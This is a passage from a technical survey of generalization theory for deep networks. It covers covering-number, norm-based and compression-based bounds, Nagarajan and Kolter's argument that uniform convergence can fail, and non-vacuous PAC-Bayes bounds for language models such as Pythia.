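The two rates apply to different amounts of data. The entropy of a network of fixed size eventually grows like ln(1/ε), so a packing of order ε^(-2) can exist only down to a certain tolerance. The lower bound can therefore hold only while the network is large compared with the data, and the theorem does require a large number of inputs. Ignoring constants, P/n drops below n^(-1/2) when n exceeds P², which is 3.6 × 10^15 examples for 60 million weights. Language models trained on 20 tokens per weight are far below that threshold.

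The result still does not explain their learning curves. The exponents fitted to large language models are mostly below 1/2, and a lower bound of n^(-1/2) is consistent with a slower decline but does not predict one. The size of the bound also depends heavily on the weights. Over 60 layers, V is about 10^18 if the sum averages 2 per layer and about 10^(-18) if it averages 1/2.

### Transformers of unlimited depth

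The entropy formula for fully connected networks grows like L² at fixed width, so it becomes infinite as the depth increases. Shu and colleagues nevertheless derive a learning rate for models of unlimited depth. They conclude that the loss approaches its limit at a rate of

n^(-1/2) + P^(-1/2) + b^k,

where k is the number of training steps and b is a constant below 1.

The two results are compatible because Shu and colleagues study a much smaller class. Beyond some depth, their blocks of layers must not stretch distances when applied repeatedly, and they must approach a common limiting block fast enough that the sum of their differences from it is finite. For any tolerance, one can then replace every block beyond a certain depth with the limiting block and keep the error below that tolerance. The amplification that dominates the count for fully connected networks cannot occur.

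Shu and colleagues tested the second condition on open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 by feeding the internal state at one depth into every other layer. Later layers changed the state very little, except for the last few. This supports the condition for most of the network, but not at the end, where the theory requires the changes to be small.

The exponent 1/2 for data comes from the theorem's assumption that the entropy is at most a constant times ε^(-2), not from the architecture. Under that assumption, Dudley's integral gives n^(-1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. The covering-number estimates for infinitely deep networks, which are meant to justify the assumption, need further conditions. The derivation also assumes that a perfect predictor has zero loss and that the trained model fits its data perfectly, neither of which is true of language models.

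Shu and colleagues call their law consistent with the experiments of Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. All three are power laws, but the exponents fitted in the experiments were 0.095 for Kaplan et al. and 0.28 for Hoffmann et al.

### Why the count cannot give the observed exponent

For the main designs, the growth of the worst-case count is largely known. Softmax attention with unlimited weights is the main exception.

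| Networks | Measure | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected ReLU, weights up to B | entropy | W²L ln((W+1)^L B^L/ε) | the same |
| Threshold neurons, any weights | VC dimension | P ln P | P ln P |
| ReLU, any weights | VC dimension | PL ln(P/L) | PL ln P |
| Hard-attention transformers, any weights | VC dimension | PL ln(TP/L) | PL ln(TP) |
| Softmax transformers of fixed size, any weights | VC dimension | T | T⁴ |

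All entries omit constant factors.

For a network of fixed size, these counts imply only the classical exponents, 1/2 and 1. Better constants would lower the bound but not change the exponent.

If the network grows in proportion to the data, the entropy count is no better than the VC bound. At 20 tokens per weight, the entropy per token is (L ln(W+1) + ln(1/ε))/20. Doubling the example network's width to 2,000 quadruples the number of weights and tokens and raises the entropy per token from 21 to 23 nats.

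Between these cases, the result depends on how fast the network grows with the number of examples n, and the best growth rate depends on the function to be learned. Ou and Bölcskei work this out for Lipschitz functions on an interval, using networks of fixed width whose depth L grows like n^(1/6). The entropy of these networks grows like L², or n^(1/3), so the entropy per example falls like n^(-2/3). The squared approximation error falls like L^(-4), which is also n^(-2/3). The excess squared loss therefore falls like n^(-2/3), the best possible rate for these functions. The exponent 2/3 reflects the entropy of the Lipschitz functions, and the covering numbers of the networks show only that using networks does not make it worse.

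The same example weakens the case for inferring an entropy exponent from the growth of the best network. In Shi and Liao's analysis, the number of weights would grow like n^(1/3) for this problem, but here it grows like n^(1/6) because a deeper network can use more precise weights. The estimate of p = 4.5 for word models thus depends on how the networks grew as well as on the task.

The covering number of a whole architecture is also the same for any training data, whether photographs, English text or random labels, and it includes weight settings that training may never reach. Yet the scaling exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured varied far more with the task than with the network design.

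## Bounds based on weight norms

An experiment in 2016 showed that counting a network's weights explains little about how well it generalizes, so theorists looked for bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights instead.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained ordinary image classifiers without changing any settings. A network with 1.6 million weights learned all the random labels, as it had the real ones. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on the real labels and 10%, the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes,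 a network learned 95% of about a million random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks also learned the labels of images made of pure noise.

The generalisation gap was therefore 14 percentage points in one case and 90 in the other, with the same architecture and training algorithm. A bound that depends only on these two things has to hold in both cases, so it cannot be lower than 90 points in either.

This rules out the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, a related measure that many later proofs use, as explanations. To compute Rademacher complexity, one gives each training input a random label of +1 or −1, finds the function in the class that agrees best with these labels, and averages the agreement over all random labellings. A class that can fit any labels has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, the highest possible value. The experiment also rules out uniform stability, which limits how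 much the loss can change when one training example changes, because the definition of uniform stability does not depend on the true labels.

Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, does not explain the difference either. The network that reached 86% accuracy on real labels had none, and adding weight decay and randomly cropped images raised its accuracy only to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that training could not have been limited to a simple class of functions, because the networks fit the random labels.

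The blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* notes that the random-label experiment rules out only complexity measures that ignore the data. A network may need larger weights to memorise random labels than to learn real ones, so a bound that depends on the trained weights could differ between the two cases.

Bounds of this kind already existed for linear predictors, which output a weighted sum of their inputs. If the weight vector has length at most M and every input has length at most B, the gap is at most of order MB/√n, however many weights there are. Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that gradient descent on a linear model picks a solution with small weights among the solutions that fit the data.

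### A covering argument layer by layer

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) extended this idea to deep networks. Its bound uses two measures of each layer's weight matrix. The first, the spectral norm s, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The second, b, is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors, after subtracting a reference matrix fixed before training, such as zero or the initial weights.

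The bound also depends on the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For every margin γ at once, and apart from logarithms and a small term for the probability of failure,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + B R/(γ√n),

where B is the typical length of an input and

R = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2).

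The proof starts with a cover for a single layer. A matrix with a limited b is close to an average of k simple matrices, each with only one nonzero entry, and the error of the average shrinks like 1/√k regardless of the matrix's size. A tolerance of ε requires k of about b²B²/ε². For a layer with W inputs and W outputs there are about 2W² simple matrices to choose from, so the entropy is about

(b²B²/ε²) × ln(2W²).

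The proof then tracks the errors through the layers, as in the rounding argument for fully connected networks, but each layer now multiplies an error by at most s. An error made in one layer therefore grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of all later layers. The entropies of the layers add up, and dividing the total tolerance optimally among the layers gives the powers 2/3 and 3/2 in R. The entropy of the whole class is about R²B²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. This is the case p = 2, for which Dudley's integral gives n^(-1/2) with a logarithmic factor.

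Dividing by the margin corrects for the scale of the weights. Doubling all the weights of a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies its outputs by 32 and changes no classification. The margins and the product of spectral norms also grow 32-fold, so R/γ stays the same.

*Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) distinguishes this kind of bound from parameter counting. In parameter counting, the number of weights multiplies the bound and their size appears only inside a logarithm. A norm-based bound reverses these roles, so it is an improvement only if the norms are small. For example, suppose a network has five layers of 1,000 neurons whose matrices rotate their inputs without stretching them, and the reference is zero. Then each s is 1 and each b is 1,000, so R is about 11,000. With B/γ = 1, the bound falls below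 100% only at about 125 million examples, although the network has just 5 million weights. Using the initial weights as the reference greatly lowers b if training changes the weights only slightly.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the bound on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. Random labels gave larger products of spectral norms and smaller margins relative to R, consistent with the theory. The norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had stopped changing, but the normalised margins stabilised. MNIST's handwritten digits were much easier than CIFAR-10 by this measure. The bound therefore ranks these tasks in a sensible order, which a count over the whole architecture cannot do.

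Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound by a different method. Bartlett and colleagues showed that this bound is never tighter than their own.

### Removing width and depth

For linear predictors, the bound does not depend on the number of weights. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) asked in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* when the same can hold for deep networks. They limited the Frobenius norm of each layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. An earlier bound of this type did not depend on width but contained a factor of 2^L for L layers.

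The factor arises because the proof removes one layer at a time, and each removal of a ReLU costs a factor of 2. Golowich and colleagues applied the same steps to an exponential of the Rademacher complexity and took the logarithm at the end. The factor 2^L then becomes L ln 2, and a suitable choice of scale reduces it to √L. With F for the product of the Frobenius norms, the bound is of order

B F √(L/n).

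They also removed the depth completely. A matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm, and the two are equal only if every output of the matrix points along the same line. If F is limited while the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ, then in a very deep network some layer must come close to this case. Everything after that layer depends on essentially a single number, so a shallow network followed by a function of one variable approximates the whole. The resulting bound is of order

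B F √(ln(F/Γ)) / n^(1/4).

The depth-free bound shrinks more slowly as n grows, with an exponent of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Ignoring constants, it is tighter only when the depth L exceeds √n times the logarithm, which means more than 1,000 layers for a million examples.

The bound still depends on network size through F. Golowich and colleagues proved that limiting the spectral norm alone cannot give a size-independent bound, because the Rademacher complexity then has a lower limit that grows with the square root of the width. They also call a constant limit on F quite restrictive in practice, since even a Frobenius norm of 2 per layer makes F equal to 2^L. A rotation of 1,000 inputs has a Frobenius norm of about 32, and five such layers give an F of about 30 million.

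A bound that doesn't depend on size can also shrink very slowly as the number of examples n grows. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) studies linear predictors with many outputs and a Frobenius norm of at most M. Its size-independent guarantee of accuracy ε takes a number of examples exponential in M²/ε². The guaranteed error therefore falls roughly like M/√(ln n), more slowly than any power of n.

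For one family of networks, limiting the weight norm also limits the information in the weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that if the absolute values of such a network's weights, each raised to a fixed power, sum to S, then the network can be described in about S log₂ S bits, up to constants. The bound for finite classes then applies, however many weights the network has.

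### Transformers and the length of the input

The VC dimension of a softmax transformer with unlimited weights grows at least in proportion to the input length T. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, showed that limits on the weight norms reduce this to a logarithm. Because small changes in the attention scores have a limited effect on the softmax shares whatever the value of T, the cover has to control only the largest error at any token, and n inputs of T tokens behave like nT separate vectors. The entropy is proportional to

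C^(O(L)) × ln(nT)/ε²,

where C depends on the spectral norms and the remaining factors depend on the width and on other norms. With a million examples, lengthening the input from 1,000 tokens to a million raises ln(nT) by a third and the bound on the gap by about 15%.

Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers to find which three of T random bits determine a label, where the label is 1 only if all three bits are 1. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than T, which is consistent with the theory.

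Trauger and Tewari removed the number of tokens T from the bound. A linear map is determined by what it does to the standard basis vectors, so a cover that works for those vectors works for any number of tokens. But the bound assumes a limit on the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries, and this sum usually grows with the width.

The depth factor remains in both results. If C is 2, 24 layers contribute a factor of about 17 million. The bound of Edelman and colleagues avoids this factor only if no layer stretches its input. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) improves the dependence on n and proves an excess risk bound of order 1/n. Its exponent of 1 is even further from the exponents fitted to language models than the 1/2 of the other bounds.

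### Norms that grow with the data

All these bounds have the form of a complexity term divided by a power of n, so they shrink as data are added only if the complexity term stays roughly constant. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) was the first paper to examine closely whether it does.

They trained fully connected networks, five layers deep with 1,024 neurons per layer, on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They updated the weights after each example and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training set with a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule makes the runs comparable because every network fits its data equally well.

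As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell like n^(-0.43). The distance between the initial and final weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew like n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error fell by more than two thirds, while the bounds rose more than sixfold.

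Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the experiment under other conditions.

| Network and training | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, 1,024 neurons wide, batch size 1 | n^(-0.43) | n^0.68 |
| The same, with γ set to the median margin | n^(-0.43) | n^0.48 |
| 128 neurons wide | not given | n^0.94 |
| 2,000 neurons wide | not given | n^0.79 |
| Batch size 32 | n^(-0.44) | n^(-0.23) |
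| One hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | n^(-0.35) | n^(-0.07) |

The result depends on the batch size, the number of examples per weight update. With batches of 32, the bounds fell, but only about half as fast as the error. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weights, which enlarges the norms without making the predictions worse.

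Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the weights outward, so they also tried squared loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance. The distance from the initial weights still grew like n^0.35. In case the weights cluster around a point other than the initial weights, they measured the distance between networks trained from the same starting point on two different samples. That distance grew as well.

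For a fixed network, the old parameter-counting bounds at least shrink like n^(-1/2). Norm-based bounds replace the number of weights, which is a large constant, with norms that grow with n.

### An example where uniform convergence fails

A better norm might not solve the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no norm can help, because every two-sided uniform convergence bound (one that limits the absolute difference between training and test error) fails.

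A few coordinates of their inputs contain a signal that reveals the label, y = +1 or −1, and a much larger number D contain random noise with a total squared length of about 32. The learner is a linear classifier that starts at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights on the signal then point in the right direction, and its weights on the noise are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

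When n = 1,000 and D = 10 million, the signal contributes 4y to the output on a new example. The noise contributes a random amount of typical size 0.3, because the new example's noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in every training example. The classifier therefore makes almost no errors on new examples. On a training example, the noise contributes another 32y, because the weights include that example's own noise vector.

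Now suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and labels the same. The output becomes 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. Yet the altered training set is as probable as the original, since noise and reversed noise have the same distribution.

A uniform convergence bound must hold for every classifier in the class on all but a small fraction of training sets, say 5%. Reversal pairs each set with an equally likely one, so for at least 90% of training sets, neither the set nor its reversal is an exception. The bound must then hold on the reversed set for the classifier trained on the original. That classifier has almost 0 test error but 100% error on the reversed set, so the bound cannot be much below 100%.

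Restricting the class does not help, because the argument uses only classifiers that the algorithm produces, all of which have a tiny test error. The usual norm-based bound also fails here, since the length of the weight vector grows like √n, which cancels the √n in the denominator.

To test whether real training can produce the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as n^(-0.5) as the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally probable training set. The network misclassified all the moved points. Its decision boundary lies between the spheres almost everywhere, but bulges outward or inward near each training point. Nagarajan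 and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and irregular close to the training data.

### Replies and refinements

The classifier in this construction does badly on a peculiar training set but well on new data, which is harmless because users worry about the opposite. The argument would not apply to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the test error exceeds the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this but know of no easy way to make the existing tools truly one-sided. PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to a random choice among many weight settings and which theorists usually state in one-sided form, are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

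One can also object that the examples are special. In the linear case, the signal weakens like 1/√n and the number of noise coordinates must exceed n, so the data distribution changes as the sample grows. The experiment with spheres uses a fixed distribution, but it resembles no natural dataset. Nobody has proved the same failure for photographs or text. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, as does Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*.

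These limits on the theorem are fair, since it shows only that uniform convergence can fail. They do not affect the MNIST measurements, which involve ordinary data and networks. The theorem is also consistent with the classical result that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability concerns every possible data source, while the puzzle about networks concerns one algorithm on one source.

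Another response is to make the bounds depend more closely on the trained network and its data. Using the product of spectral norms amounts to assuming that every layer stretches some input as much as possible. This rarely happens to real inputs, and Bartlett and colleagues had already asked whether an average could replace this worst case.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses loss function augmentation for this purpose. The proof adds to the loss a penalty that applies whenever the signal inside the network exceeds a chosen size. For each layer, the largest signal measured on the data then replaces the product of the norms of all earlier layers, but the norms of the later layers remain in the bound. For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow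 Neural Networks* (2026) similarly replaces the length of the longest possible input with an average over the training inputs, and measures the hidden weights from their initial values.

Ledent and colleagues also use the fact that trained weight matrices often have low rank, so they act on only a few directions. They split each matrix into its strong directions, whose parameters they count, and a weak remainder, whose norm they limit. An index p between 0 and 2 sets the division. At p = 0 the product of norms disappears and the number of examples needed is of order W r L², where r is the rank. For five layers of 1,000 neurons and a rank of 10, that is 250,000 examples, compared with 25 million for matrices of full rank. At larger p the bound behaves more like a norm-based one.

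Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) extend the method to transformers in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* and allow a different p for every matrix, chosen after training. The depth factor C^L becomes C^(Lp/(p+2)). For C = 2, 24 layers and p = 1, this reduces the factor from about 17 million to 256. On a family of small published language models, the leading term of their bound grew much more slowly with depth and width than that of Edelman and colleagues. They compared models of different sizes, so the result does not show how the term changes with the amount of training data.

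A more radical change is to let the class depend on the sample. A bound that covers only the weights visited during one training run need not involve evaluating a network on another run's data, which is the step that makes uniform convergence fail in the example. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) collects results of this kind.

### The exponents of norm-based bounds

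None of these bounds reproduces a measured data exponent. At fixed norms, the exponent in n comes from the proof technique and is the same for every dataset. It is 1/2 for most of the bounds, 1/4 for the depth-free version and 1 for the fast rate. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) considers the extreme case of a data source that produces only two different examples, each equally likely. A network that has seen both makes no mistakes, and the chance of missing one of them after n draws is 2 × 2^(-n). The true gap is therefore exponentially small in n, while standard norm-based methods give n^(-1/2).

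If the norms are allowed to vary, the bound's exponent depends on how they grow. A bound of the form A/√n, where A grows like n^a, matches an error that falls like n^(-β) only if a = 1/2 − β. For the MNIST networks with batch size 1, a would have to be 0.07, but the measured rise in the bounds implies 1.18. The required and implied values are 0.06 and 0.27 for batch size 32, and 0.15 and 0.43 for the network with one hidden layer. Nagarajan and Kolter also cite a bound for networks with few layers that falls like n^(-0.16), much more slowly than the n^(-0.43) they observed for the error.

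Similar reasoning applies to *Provable Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Nets* (2025), which bounds the generalization gap for transformers by √(R ln n/n), where R is the effective rank of the attention matrices. The bound would follow a slower power law if R grew as a suitable power of n, but the exponent would have to come from measurements of trained networks or from a separate theory.

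Favero raises the same difficulty for norm-based bounds in general, since they require the norms after training, which no one can yet derive in advance. He adds that some of these bounds rise as generalisation improves. A theory of how the norms grow with n would turn such a bound into a prediction of the exponent, at least for classifiers that fit their training data. It would still explain little about language models trained in a single pass, which have almost no gap between training and test loss.

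## Bounds based on compression

Compression-based bounds measure a trained network by its description length, the number of bits needed to encode it in a code fixed before seeing the data. The complexity term then depends on the function that training produced rather than on every function the architecture could compute. Norm-based bounds instead use the size of the weights, which tends to grow with the amount of training data.

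### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The bound for a finite class splits the tolerated failure probability δ equally among the class's |H| functions. The union bound also allows unequal shares, as long as they add up to at most δ and we choose them before seeing the data.

We can choose the shares using a code that assigns each function h a binary string of length L(h), in which no string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(-L(h)) add up to at most 1, so we can give each function the share δ × 2^(-L(h)).

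For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one function's test loss exceeds its training loss by more than ε to exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to the function's share and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every function at once,

test loss ≤ training loss + sqrt((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

If every string has length log₂|H|, this reduces to the bound for a finite class. In general, each function has its own bound, which is tighter when its string is shorter, and the class can be infinite. No string may be a prefix of another. Finzi and colleagues note that any code can meet this condition by adding about 2 log₂ L + 1 bits to a string of L bits, which is 41 bits for a million-bit string.

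*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes how to reduce the description length further when many weight settings work equally well. If a million settings are equally good, the choice among them can encode an unrelated message of about 20 bits, and we can subtract those bits from the description length. PAC-Bayesian bounds generalize this idea by replacing L(h) ln 2 with the KL divergence between the distribution of acceptable settings and a distribution fixed in advance. They bound the average loss of a setting drawn at random from the first distribution.

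### Codebooks and codes

An ε-cover is a codebook, a numbered list of N(ε) functions. Writing down a function's number takes log₂ N(ε) bits, however simple the function is. For the fully connected network with 60 million weights, the list has to cover every possible weight setting, which is why rounding takes 612 bits per weight.

Fewer than 2^k functions can have strings shorter than k bits, so a code can give short strings to some functions only by giving longer ones to others. A code fixed before training therefore gives a tight bound only if training ends at a function with a short string.

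Choosing a prompt, the written instruction for a language model, is a simple example. Suppose a developer tries prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and keeps the one with the fewest errors on 500 labelled examples. A code that gives all such prompts the same length needs 216 nats, and with δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap is 47 percentage points. If the code is instead based on a language model that gives each token of the chosen prompt a probability of about 1 in 20, the prompt needs 60 nats and the bound falls to 25 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise argues that, with few examples, a uniform distribution over prompts can make the bound vacuous and a more informative one can tighten it.

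Codes can also be combined with covers. If the trained network has no short encoding but a nearby function does, the bound applies to the nearby function instead.

### Compressed image classifiers

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, turned this into a general method. Suppose a compressed network has q weights with r possible values each, and its outputs stay within γ of the trained network's outputs on all n training examples. Its test error is then at most the share of training examples that the trained network classifies with a margin below γ, plus a term of order

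sqrt(q ln r / n).

A compression bound requires only the compressed networks to form a small class fixed in advance. A covering argument would also have to limit the class of the original network.

To compress a layer, Arora and colleagues multiplied its weight matrix, entry by entry, with each of k random matrices of 1s and −1s, summed each product, and kept only the k sums. Anyone who knows the random matrices can rebuild an approximation of the weights from these sums. The error resembles random noise, which trained networks dampen. They tested the dampening on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, by adding noise a tenth as large as a layer's input. The noise shrank rapidly in later layers, whereas the product of spectral norms assumes the worst case, in which every layer amplifies it as much as possible.

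Ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor for depth, the method needed only 1% to 3% of the original number of weights in most later layers, but four to six times the original number in two earlier layers. The total exceeds 4 million, compared with 50,000 training images, so the bound was still vacuous. Norm-based bounds calculated the same way were much larger, at least 10^15.

The guarantee covered only the compressed network. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, extended it to the original one.

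*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first informative error guarantee for a network of practical size, obtained by compressing a trained network with a standard pipeline. The compressed network took up 358 kilobytes, and the bound on its error was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained much shorter descriptions by restricting training. They set the weights to θ₀ + Pw, with a random starting point θ₀ and random matrix P fixed in advance, and trained only w, a short list of numbers. They then rounded the entries of w to a few levels and encoded the more common levels with shorter strings. For MNIST, the description took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,100 nats. With 60,000 images, the formula above limits the gap to 13 percentage points. A sharper version of the formula gave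 a bound of 11.6% on the test error.

| Dataset | Error when guessing | Bound on test error | Best bound by earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 21.7% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 99% | 94.6% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 96.5% |

These bounds depend on the data. After shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues obtained only error bounds of 100%, because a network that fitted the random labels needed a longer description than the training data did. Shuffling the pixels made convolutional networks, which exploit the layout of an image, much less compressible, but it made no difference to networks that ignore the layout.

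They also showed that some of the tightest bounds in the literature explain little. Using part of the training data to design the code lowers the bound for CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, but most of the learning then takes place before the code is fixed, and the bound does not cover it. Testing the partly trained network on the remaining images gave guarantees about as good.

A bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 is still nearly eight times the 7.55% error of the VGG-19 classifier. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also question how the method responds to the amount of data. In their experiments, the complexity term stayed almost constant as the training set grew and was similar for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Most of the bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large and rose with n. A constant description length, like a constant norm, gives the gap an exponent of 1/2 on every dataset.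 This is partly built into the experiment, since the length depends mainly on how many numbers w contains, which Zhang and Louis held fixed along each curve.

### Language models: from documents to tokens

Text posed two new problems, because successive words are not independent and log loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) avoided the first by treating whole documents as the independent examples. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing among the V tokens of the vocabulary. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α) bits, which is 18.9 bits for V = 50,257 and α = 0.1.

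There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model had to be compressed to an extremely small size. It was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million weights, and training could change the weights only in ways that a short list of numbers could describe. The bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Compression raised the loss on held-out text from 4.35 bits per token to 10.53, and the compressed model's output was often ungrammatical.

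Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) counted tokens instead, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Given the preceding text, the difference between the model's loss on a token and its expected loss has mean zero. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, and it concentrates around zero much as a sum of independent terms does. Because the bound's denominator is now billions of tokens, moderate compression was enough to obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights and writes good text.

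These bounds apply to the loss on a next token redrawn after a passage from the training data. They do not directly cover the loss on entirely new documents.

### A bound that uses the spread of the losses

Finzi and colleagues start from the description length per token, in nats:

C = (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

The earlier token-level bound on the gap is of order Δ√C, where Δ is the range of the loss. When C is small, √C is much larger than C. The square root appears because the proof assumes that every loss could vary across the whole range, although a good model's losses usually stay much closer to the values it predicts for them.

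Their inequality uses this. Let S² be the average squared difference between the loss on a token and the loss that the model's own predictions imply on average. For any number t between 0 and 1/Δ chosen in advance, with high probability,

gap ≤ C/t + t S²/(1 − tΔ).

A larger t lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best t, the bound becomes

gap ≤ ΔC + 2S√C.

If S is small, the gap is proportional to C rather than √C. This resembles the improvement from n^(-1/2) to 1/n when the class contains a perfect predictor. The best t isn't known in advance, so Finzi and colleagues try 1,000 values, which adds only about 7 nats to the total description length. They also replace 2S with a sharper quantity, Σ, which is about a fifth as large.

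Mixing in a little uniform guessing again limits the loss. With the best share, this costs at most √(2C) and replaces Δ with ln V, so

test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss.

The last term is the increase in training loss from storing the weights with few bits. The left-hand side is the test loss of the rounded and smoothed model.

For P weights with b bits each, L(h) is bP bits. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per weight, C is b ln 2/20. With b = 3, C is about 0.104, which the paper rounds to 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000, ln V is about 11.

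| Term | Typical value in nats per token | As networks and data grow together |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.22 | constant |
| √(2C), from the uniform guessing | 0.47 | constant |
| Rounding loss | 0.10 | falls |
| Σ√C, from the spread of the losses | 0.03 | falls |
| Total | 1.8 | nearly constant |

The total is well below the vacuous level of about 11 nats. The older bound, Δ√(C/2), would give at least 2.5 nats for the gap alone.

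### The Pythia experiment

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and public training data and intermediate versions. For each size, they took the version trained on about 20 tokens per weight and rounded its weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method. They estimated the losses on 10,000 tokens and required 99% confidence. They left out the largest model because it no longer worked after the rounding.

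With 4 bits, C is 0.139 and the term C ln V is 1.50 nats. The smoothing term is 0.53 nats, so these two terms add up to 2.03 nats at every model size, and only the other two terms can fall. Σ followed the fit 0.27 + 8,337 P^(-0.54), so Σ√C falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to 0.12 nats at 7 billion. The worked sum uses a Σ of 0.1, while the fit never goes below 0.27, but using 0.27 would add only about 0.06 nats to the total.

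The bound on the test loss improved with scale, mostly because the training loss fell. The bound on the generalization gap stayed nearly flat because C does not change when the numbers of bits and tokens per weight are fixed. A constant bound of 2 nats does not rule out the gap eventually dominating the loss.

The bound would fall if larger networks tolerated coarser rounding, and Finzi and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Rounding raises the loss roughly in proportion to the curvature of the loss in the directions in which the weights move. For a rounding method called QuIP, the increase is at most about

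2^(-2b) × (√h₁ + √h₂ + … + √h_P)²/P,

apart from logarithms, where h₁, h₂ and so on are the curvatures in P perpendicular directions. If all directions are equally curved, this grows with P. If the curvatures fall off faster than 1/i, where i is their rank, it shrinks, and fewer bits are enough. The measured curvatures fell off fast enough, but the version of QuIP in the argument is too slow to run on real models.

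### Information and the area under the loss curve

The second route does not count weights, because a random seed describes the whole network before training and everything training adds comes from the data. Prequential coding, which goes back to Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen in 1984, measures how much the data adds.

Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions. The encoding's length in nats equals the model's total loss on that batch. Both then train on the batch in the same way, so their models stay identical, and move on to the next one. The message's length is therefore the sum of these losses, which is the area under the loss curve. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model.

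To estimate the information in the model alone, Finzi and colleagues subtract the cost of encoding the same text with the finished model. Per token, this leaves

C ≈ average loss during the run − final loss.

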